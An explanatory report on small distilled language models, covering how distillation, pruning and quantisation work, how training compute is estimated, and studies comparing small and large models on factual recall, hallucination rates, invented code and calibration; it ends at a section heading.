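# Small distilled AI models: their risks and what frontier safety rules cover

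## What is a small distilled model, and how is one made?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A small language model is much smaller than the largest models of its time and is trained with much less computation. In this report, "small" usually means under about 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the program. The largest models run in data centres, but small ones can fit on a laptop or a phone. Companies also use small models to run cheap online services and as safety filters. Developers make many of them by distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model (the teacher).

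Most safety effort goes to the largest models. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) uses the term "Big Compute" for the prevailing outlook, in which regulators and companies expect danger to grow with the computation behind a model and so watch the few firms that can afford the most of it. This outlook led companies to create frontier safety frameworks, which are published commitments to test their most capable models for severe dangers and to add safeguards when tests show them. Kembery noted that some companies used the amount of training computation as one of the triggers in early frameworks. But someone who asks a phone to summarise a message may be using a small model, and may never knowingly use a frontier one. Do small models carry risks of their own, and if so, do any existing rules cover them?

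### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Text enters a language model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In ordinary training the developer's software runs the model over a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the token that really came next, and nudges the parameters so that the real token becomes likelier. The work consists of floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions and multiplications, and the total for the whole run is the model's training compute. A standard approximation gives it from two numbers:

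training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The estimate leaves out the extra computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which is a small share of the total when the model is wide compared with the length of the text it processes.

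Take Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta planned to use around 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its flagship of the same generation, about 53 times as much as for the small model. Almost all of that gap comes from the flagship's size. Meta's calculation paired the larger budget with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, only slightly more text than the small model was trained on. The 8-billion-parameter model had 1,875 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed training budget is about 20. Developers overtrain small models like this on purpose. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues point out in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that running a popular model typically costs far more than training it,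 so extra training that makes a smaller model good enough can pay for itself.

One result is that size and compute drift apart. These figures come from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data by the company DatologyAI:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-1 | 2 billion | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
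| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, 400 billion in all | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen3-1.7B is smaller than Sarvam-1 and took nearly eight times the compute. Qwen3-8B took more than Trinity Large, which has fifty times its parameters. (Trinity is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its parameters on any one token, and the formula counts only those.)

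The words "of its day" also matter in the definition, because a new small model can outperform an older, much larger one on some tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model of 2.3 billion parameters with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 of the previous generation. The smaller model scores slightly higher on hard science questions (43.4 against 42.4) and much higher on competition mathematics (37.5 against 20.8), but lower on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (60.0 against 67.6). Some of the gain probably comes from a mode in which the newer model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google calls 2.3 billion the model's "effective" size, which excludes lookup tables that bring the total to about 5 billion.

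### Three ways to distil

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation and described its basic method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They started from the observation that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than it gives "carrot". That ratio contains information about how the network generalises that the label "BMW" alone does not.

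The original form of distillation therefore matches probabilities. Suppose that after some stretch of text there are three possible next tokens, and the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and the divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. To reduce it, the training software adjusts each token's raw score (its logit) according to the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1 for the three tokens. The first token's score goes up and the other two come down a little. If the same student trained instead on plain text in which the first token came next, the target would be 1, 0 and 0, and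 the differences would be −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. That step would push the probabilities of the other two tokens towards zero, although both are reasonable continuations. The student would need many texts with the same opening to learn the probabilities that the teacher supplies at once. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) calls the full distribution a richer signal than the chosen words alone in this sense.

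The general loss has one more dial, the temperature T. If the teacher's logits are vᵢ and the student's are zᵢ, then

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

loss = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

At T = 1 the example gives a loss of 0.887, of which 0.802 is the teacher's uncertainty and 0.085 is the divergence. Training the student cannot change the teacher's uncertainty, so minimising the loss also minimises the divergence. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives this split in general form. Raising T flattens both distributions. At T = 2 the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. This helps when the teacher is nearly certain and its interesting preferences are in probabilities of one in a million, which would otherwise be too small to affect the loss. Flattening also weakens the correction to the student,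 and the factor T² compensates for this.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When they also trained the smaller one to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the 146-error network had none of the standard protections against overfitting and the large one had several. For language models, temperature has turned out to matter less. Busbridge and colleagues got their best student models at a temperature of 1. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models on a larger model's token probabilities, and the formula in *Gemma 2* (2024) has no temperature term.

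A developer can also train the student on text the teacher wrote. This doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models don't need to share a vocabulary of tokens, as they do in the simple form of probability matching. The developer collects prompts, saves the teacher's answers, perhaps throws out bad ones, and trains the student on the rest as if it were any other text. DeepSeek's R1 model has served as a teacher in this way. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports its own experiments, in which an 8-billion-parameter student trained on answers to 400,000 prompts scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

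With this method, the student trains only on texts that the teacher would write. In use, it has to continue from its own output, where an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training data. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from older work on imitation learning, in which a student that errs at a small rate ε on the teacher's texts can accumulate total error that grows as fast as εn² over n steps.

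On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write an answer, mistakes included, and the teacher score every token of it. In Thinking Machines' version, the penalty on a token is the logarithm of the student's probability for it minus the logarithm of the teacher's. In the three-token example, a student that picks the third token gets a penalty of ln(0.2/0.1), about 0.69, while one that picks the first gets ln(0.5/0.7), about −0.34, which is a small reward. The average penalty, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.092 nats. This is the same kind of divergence taken in the opposite direction.

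Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The much larger teacher most heavily penalized the tokens where the student's reasoning started to go wrong. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

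Developers combine these methods. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba trained its models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, first on text from larger Qwen3 models and then on their own text, with a larger model's probabilities as the target. In the team's comparison, which Thinking Machines reproduces, the second step raised a score on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 74.4 using 1,800 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning, which rewards only the finished answer, raised it to 67.6 using 17,920 GPU hours.

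### What the student receives

The student learns the teacher's behaviour on the prompts that somebody chose. It does not get the teacher's parameters or training data, and it learns little of what the teacher knows about subjects outside those prompts. The small Qwen3 models each went through about 36 trillion tokens of ordinary training before distillation began, so most of the facts in them must come from that training and must fit into their own few billion parameters. Thinking Machines repeats a warning from earlier research on imitating commercial chatbots that a student trained on a teacher's text can pick up its style and confidence without its accuracy.

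A better teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that as the teacher improved, the student improved at first and then got worse. They attribute this "capacity gap" to a difference in how much the two models can learn, which depends only partly on size. They measured how well the students predicted held-out English web text, so the result isn't direct evidence about truthfulness or safety.

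A student can also learn things that its examples don't plainly show. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the material they used for distillation, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After the researchers corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it got 98.6% of them right.

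Distillation may or may not pass on the teacher's safety behaviour. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually late in its training and with examples of the refusals its developer wants. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists instructions for real-world harm, hate speech and sexual material involving children among the content that Google's training measures and tests aim to prevent. If a developer distils only on mathematics problems, the teacher has no harmful requests to refuse, so the student sees no refusals to imitate. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, a frontier AI safety body, raises this worry about people who copy a model's abilities without permission.

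### Small, distilled, pruned, quantised

Neither "small" nor "distilled" implies the other. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters directly on web text, without a teacher. Distillation isn't limited to small models, either. The Qwen team also distilled a 30-billion-parameter model, Busbridge and colleagues included teachers smaller than their students, and Song and Zheng describe developers who merge several specialist models into one or have a model teach itself. Microsoft's small Phi models are a borderline case because, as Kembery describes, Microsoft trained them partly on textbook-style material that GPT-3.5 had generated. Whether that counts as distillation depends largely on how broadly one defines the term.

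Pruning makes a small model by cutting parts out of a large one. The developer removes the layers or units that seem to matter least, then trains what remains to recover lost performance. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares this with training from scratch. A 4-billion-parameter model cut from Llama 3.1 8B and retrained on 10 billion tokens beat a new model of the same size trained on the same tokens by an average of 19.5 percentage points over eight tests. But the pruned model also retained some of what its parent had learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the result is weak evidence that pruning would win if both methods were given equal total training, counting the parent's.

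Developers often combine pruning with distillation, using the unpruned model as the teacher. The French company Mistral made its small models this way in *Ministral 3* (2026), pruning a larger model in stages and distilling at each stage. The company reports that this took far less compute than training each size separately. *UniComp* (2026) gives a figure of about 94 billion tokens for distilling a similar 4-billion-parameter model, plus 100 billion for adapting the teacher beforehand.

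Pruning and distillation make the compute formula harder to apply. For a 4-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 94 billion tokens, the formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 0.3% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 8B itself. The formula also omits the teacher's compute. In Thinking Machines' experiment with 400,000 prompts, training the student took 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the teacher used 8.5 × 10²⁰. The training compute reported for a distilled or pruned model therefore depends on whether the figure includes the models it was made from.

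Quantisation keeps the number of parameters the same but stores each one with fewer bits. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model takes 24 gigabytes of memory at the common 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, and 7.65 gigabytes in Google's roughly 4-bit version. The smallest Gemma 4 model goes from 4.6 gigabytes to 0.8. Rounding parameters this coarsely can change a model's behaviour, so Google trains these versions with the rounding already in place. A quantised model can be any size and need not be distilled, but models on phones are quite often small, distilled and quantised.

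### Why developers make them

People use small models mostly because they are cheap to run. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 2.3-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model does around 4.6 billion operations per token, while the 31-billion-parameter version does around 62 billion, more than thirteen times as many. In quantised form, the larger model also needs 19.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.8 for the smaller one. A service that answers millions of questions a day saves money on each answer by using the smaller model. Fewer operations also mean faster replies on the same hardware. A model that fits on the user's own device can work without a connection and without sending private text elsewhere.

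A developer could make a small model without distillation by training it from scratch. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation works better if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, and if the student's training budget stays below a limit that rises with the student's size. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is the better choice. With enough data and compute, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation in any case. A company that has just built a flagship model already has a teacher, which largely explains why small models are so often released as the smaller members of a model family.

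## Are small models wrong more often?

Small models answer fewer factual questions correctly than large ones do, and the gap is widest on obscure facts. Whether they also make more false statements depends on how often they guess instead of declining when they can't produce the right answer. A model's size is a poor predictor of how often it guesses.

### Why rare facts go first

Without a search tool, a model can recall only what its parameters hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models from scratch on short biographies. Because the facts were random, the models could not infer them, and the researchers could calculate how many bits, or yes-or-no choices, they contained. For example, a birth date drawn from 67,200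 possibilities takes about 16 bits. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits per parameter, across several designs and many sizes. Each person's name and facts take roughly 53 bits in total, so a model with 100 million parameters can store just under four million people.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Their other experiments suggest some reasons why models of that size still miss so much. Models that saw each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, though putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut the loss to a factor of two. Rounding a trained model's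 parameters to 8 bits didn't reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Versions trained with the rounding in place, like Google's, may lose less. Ordinary web text is closer to the training data that gave low storage than to the data that gave 2 bits per parameter, since most facts in it appear rarely and among a lot of other text. Overtraining a small model shows it each fact more often, which brings it closer to its maximum capacity but doesn't raise that maximum.

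What drops out first is whatever the training text mentions least. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ran from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in a scholarly database, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service then checked whether the references existed and had the right details. (One of the researchers co-founded that service. In a check against human reviewers, it agreed with 94% of their ratings.) For 16 open-weight models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, the team fitted this formula:

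quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Quality combines a reference's accuracy and relevance. The formula gives 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural school dropout for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.81 and 0.35 for one with 405 billion. Making a model ten times larger helps about as much as moving to a topic with 1,600 times as many works. The fit is loose, since size and topic together explain 60% of the variation, and two models of the same size can differ by as much as 0.23.

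The researchers propose interference as the explanation. A network stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap, and recalling one also brings up traces of others. Facts that appeared often in training leave a strong signal. A smaller network has more overlap, and the facts with the weakest signals are lost first. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

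The checking service fully verified 72% of the references from Llama 3.1 405B, 63% from the 70B version and 30% from the 8B version. It could not verify any part of 42% of the 8B model's references. The real papers that the 8B model recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B model. The even smaller Llama 3.2 1B relied more on templates than on recall. Only 22 of its 215 references were verifiable, and eight of its nine on political science were the same book with different years. The prompt asked for ten references and no commentary, which left the models little room to decline. But models commonly invent fluent answers about rare subjects anyway, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

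### Newer small models have not caught up on facts

Factual recall improves with model size, even though a new small model can beat an older and much larger one at mathematics or science questions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as when a particular museum was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Reasoning doesn't help much with such questions. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Li's published estimates imply a score of about 39% for a typical model of 8 billion parameters and 70% for one of 800 billion.

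Among models of equal size released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores at equal size rose by about 2 points a month. Li's explanation is that better training can teach a model to reason with fewer parameters, while a fact such as a museum's founding year takes up the same number of bits however good the training is.

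The test's design builds in some of the link between size and score, because Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. However, size also accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, an independent set of short factual questions, although only ten of the models had published results for it.

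A small model can score close to much larger ones on a general ranking and still recall far fewer facts. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the overall index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, one point behind models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Factual accuracy now carries only 10% of that index's weight, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

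### Accuracy and guessing

Li's test scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, although they are very different to a user. AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, counts them separately.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A software agent wrote them from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. Models answer without search, under instructions to answer only when confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of correct,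 partial, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Its denominator leaves out the questions that the model got right, so it isn't the share of a model's answers that are false. Take two invented models, each facing 1,000 questions and giving no partial answers:

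| Invented example | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 30% | 59% |
| Right answers | 150 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 255 | 236 |
| No answer | 595 | 164 |
| Share of its answers that are right | 37% | 72% |
| Net score | −10.5 | 36.4 |

The large model's hallucination rate is nearly twice the small model's, but it gives slightly fewer wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly, which leaves far fewer to get wrong. Nearly three in four of the large model's answers are right, compared with fewer than half of the small model's.

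In the real results from November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, then the smallest model in Anthropic's range, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested, at 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate. Haiku was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Leaving partial answers aside, 42% of Haiku's answers and 44% of GPT-5's were right, so their answers were about equally trustworthy, but GPT-5 gave more than twice as many. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, and it may be too big to count as small here. Its score on Li's test is typical of an open-weight model with about 28 billion parameters, give or take a factor of three, and this is probably an underestimate because Haiku so readily declines to answer.

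Other small models were less reliable. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the smallest version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss did badly on both knowledge and reliability. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at launch that larger open-weight models had higher accuracy but not always a better net score. Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 on net score because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

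In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which left 3,000. Most models' net scores fell as a result, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November, at 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it got 22% of all questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59% accuracy and wrong answers on fewer than 5% of questions. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 4%. These are all flagship-class models, so the differences among them probably depend more on how their developers trained them to abstain than on size.

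### Longer answers

Short questions test one fact at a time, but people often ask for a few paragraphs about a person or a place, and a model can then get the whole subject wrong. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on requests like these. Its software picked a random entry from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three particular details, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. It then compared the answer with a description of the subject. If the two differed too much, it counted the answer as a failure to recognise the subject; otherwise, it checked the three details.

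Models of 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognise the subject an average of 54.75% of the time, compared with 11.91% for larger proprietary models, not counting abstentions. The larger models also made fewer errors in the details, but the gap was smaller, at about 25 percentage points. When a small model failed on this test, it often wrote a fluent overview of something else.

| Model | Parameters | Abstained | Failed to recognise the subject | Details wrong |
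|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 2.5% | 60.2% | 51.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 55.9% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 6.4% | 27.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 3.3% | 55.0% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 38.9% | 22.7% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 37.9% | 10.9% | 27.5% |

The two smallest models in the table, Llama and Gemma, each recognised the subject in 38.8% of all their answers. Llama declined far more often when it didn't recognise the subject, so 30% of all its answers were about the wrong thing, compared with 58.7% of Gemma's. Qwen2.5-72B is the clearest exception to the trend with size, doing no better than models a quarter as large. The automatic comparison is rough, agreeing with human judges 79% of the time. The sizes of the proprietary models are unknown.

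### Invented code

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 programming requests that can't be met. Some asked for a mathematical impossibility, such as an exact count of the distinct items in an endless stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package or feature that doesn't exist. The right response was to point out the problem. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 matched requests that were possible.

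| Size group | Models | Impossible tasks | Nonexistent packages and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or less | 4 | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% |

The percentages are the shares of requests for which the models made up a solution. Large models were much better at spotting impossible tasks, perhaps because textbooks and papers discuss the famous ones at length. But no document lists every package that doesn't exist, and 16 of the 17 models complied when asked to use *dotenv-vault-lite*, an invented JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest at 671 billion parameters, gave installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. Such answers can be dangerous because an attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent and wait for developers to install it.

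The table overstates the effect of size alone, because the four smallest models all date from 2023 or 2024 and the five largest from 2025 or 2026. Comparisons within a model family are fairer, but they give mixed results. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder made up solutions to 69% of all the requests, and the 32-billion-parameter version to 37%. The two gpt-oss models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, tied at 46%. The larger gpt-oss was slightly better on impossible tasks (26% against 30%) but no better on nonexistent packages and features (80% against 79%).

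DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which was distilled from R1, made up solutions to 68% of the requests, nearly twice the rate of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size. But distillation may not be the cause, because the Qwen model specialises in code and the two models' training also differed in other ways.

The wording of a request also affected how often models made things up. They did so 64% of the time when the request was for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Overall, the particular request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of model explained 15%.

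### Do larger models get less reliable as they write?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) argues that bigger language models are less reliable over the course of a long answer. Chakrabarti had 11 models from three families write at length about many subjects, used Claude with web search to check each claim, and estimated how the share of false claims changed from the start of a response to the end.

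On a set of 401 topics called LongFact++, Qwen3-0.6B began with 63.0% of its claims false, and the rate rose by a relative 13.9% over the response. Qwen3-32B began at 11.1% and rose by a relative 152.8%. In absolute terms:

| Model | False claims at the start | False claims at the end | Supported claims overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | about 72% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | about 28% | 75.2% |

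(The end figures are approximate because the starting rate and the rise come from different statistical fits.)

The larger model gets worse faster, but even its worst stretch is much more accurate than the small model's best. Part of the contrast comes from measuring the rise in relative terms. A false-claim rate that starts at 63% can rise by at most 59% before every claim is false, while a rate of 11% can grow ninefold. But the larger model's rate also rises more in percentage points, by 17 against 9. The odds that a claim is false, which don't have the same ceiling, roughly triple for the larger model and grow by about half for the smaller.

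Chakrabarti attributes the worsening to a model's own mistakes. Once a false claim is in the text, the model continues from it, much as a distilled student in use has to continue from its own early errors. In Qwen3-0.6B, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.71 times as likely. But the larger model was wrong less often in both cases. Its next claim was false 29% of the time after a true claim and about 50% of the time after a false one, compared with 74% and about 80% for the smaller model.

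The pattern isn't uniform. In the OLMo family, the estimated worsening on a test of biographies was smaller in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one, although the estimates are imprecise. On subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots, size helped less than it did on LongFact++. There, 37.1% of Qwen3-32B's claims were supported, compared with 42.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 16.5% for the smallest. The pattern is a good reason to check the later parts of a large model's long answers, but it isn't a reason to expect fewer errors from a small model.

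### What search can fix

All of these tests made models answer from memory. Many products let a model search the web or give it a document to answer from, so it doesn't need to have stored the fact. *Predictable Confabulations* recommends this for the rarest topics. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same view because its experiments suggest that models of common sizes can't realistically memorise all public facts. Li cites earlier work in which looking things up succeeded on less popular facts that models had failed to recall.

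None of these studies measured how much search would narrow the gap between small and large models, and Chakrabarti excluded answers based on supplied documents, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It depends partly on whether the model searches when it needs to. Suppose the two invented models from the earlier example search whenever they would otherwise give no answer, and every search succeeds. The small model goes from 150 right answers to 745, and the large one from 600 to 764, so the gap between them shrinks from 45 percentage points to about 2. Now suppose the small model had a hallucination rate of 90%. It would give 765 wrong answers and search only 85 times, ending with at most 235 right. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku, with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, may work well with search tools.

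A product could instead make the model search every time, but writing a sensible query still takes some knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that has never learned the term "MCP". It might search for "Multi Client Persistence" when the user plainly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Supplying the document directly avoids that problem, but the model still has to read it correctly.

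Software can partly check code without relying on the model's judgement. Dasu and colleagues recommend looking up package names in the public registries, whatever the model's size. This could catch many of the 47% of made-up solutions in their study that tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. Another 43% used only real packages and functions and would have run, but would have done something other than what the model claimed.

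## Can small models tell when they are wrong?

A model that could recognise its own likely mistakes could pass those questions to a search tool, a larger model or a person. Most small models are bad at this. They state high confidence whether they are right or wrong. Larger models' confidence matches their accuracy better, but mainly because they get more answers right. Many large models are overconfident too, so training seems to matter as much as size. In one experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to judge its own mathematics answers far better than before, but did much less well on general facts.

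### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

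ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in bin i and N is the total. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.195

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model got 65 answers right, so if it had claimed 65% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have told which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore separates calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Discrimination is commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has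 higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a useless one. The invented model scores 0.57. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

"Confidence" can also mean different things. A model choosing among options A to D might give the token "B" a probability of 0.6 but write "90%" when the prompt asks how sure it is. The written figure is generated text and need not match the token probability. The model might also decline to answer, which is the only one of these signals that the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate captures. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measures token probabilities and stated confidence separately in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, for each dataset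 and prompt wording, because a single calibration figure for a model would hide the differences.

Those differences can be large. In *CaliDist* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an average ECE of 0.35 with token probabilities and 0.23 with stated confidence, although the two averages cover different tests. A correction based on how well the model's answers held up against distracting material cut these to 0.04 and 0.13, respectively. Users of a finished product rarely see token probabilities, so the model's stated confidence and its decision to decline to answer matter most to them.

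### Early evidence on size

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probability a model gave each answer's letter with how often that answer was right. Calibration, the match between the two, improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. On open-ended questions, they had each model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "True". Larger models were also better at judging their own answers this way. The researchers suggest that the ability to check answers improves faster than the ability to produce them.

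The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model trained this way on trivia could partly tell which mathematics and programming questions it could answer, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those subjects. The good multiple-choice results also depended on the format, since replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

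Almost all of these were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that makes a model an assistant. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied what happened as developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions. Early models often avoided questions. Larger and more heavily trained ones avoided fewer, and gave more answers that looked sensible but were wrong. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, told Science Media Centre Spain that the bigger models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simpler questions.

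The two studies are compatible, because a model's probabilities can contain good information about its likely mistakes even if training has taught it to answer anyway. Zhou and colleagues' result reflects changes in training as well as size, so it doesn't show that a small model made today will decline to answer more often than a large one.

### Newer measurements within model families

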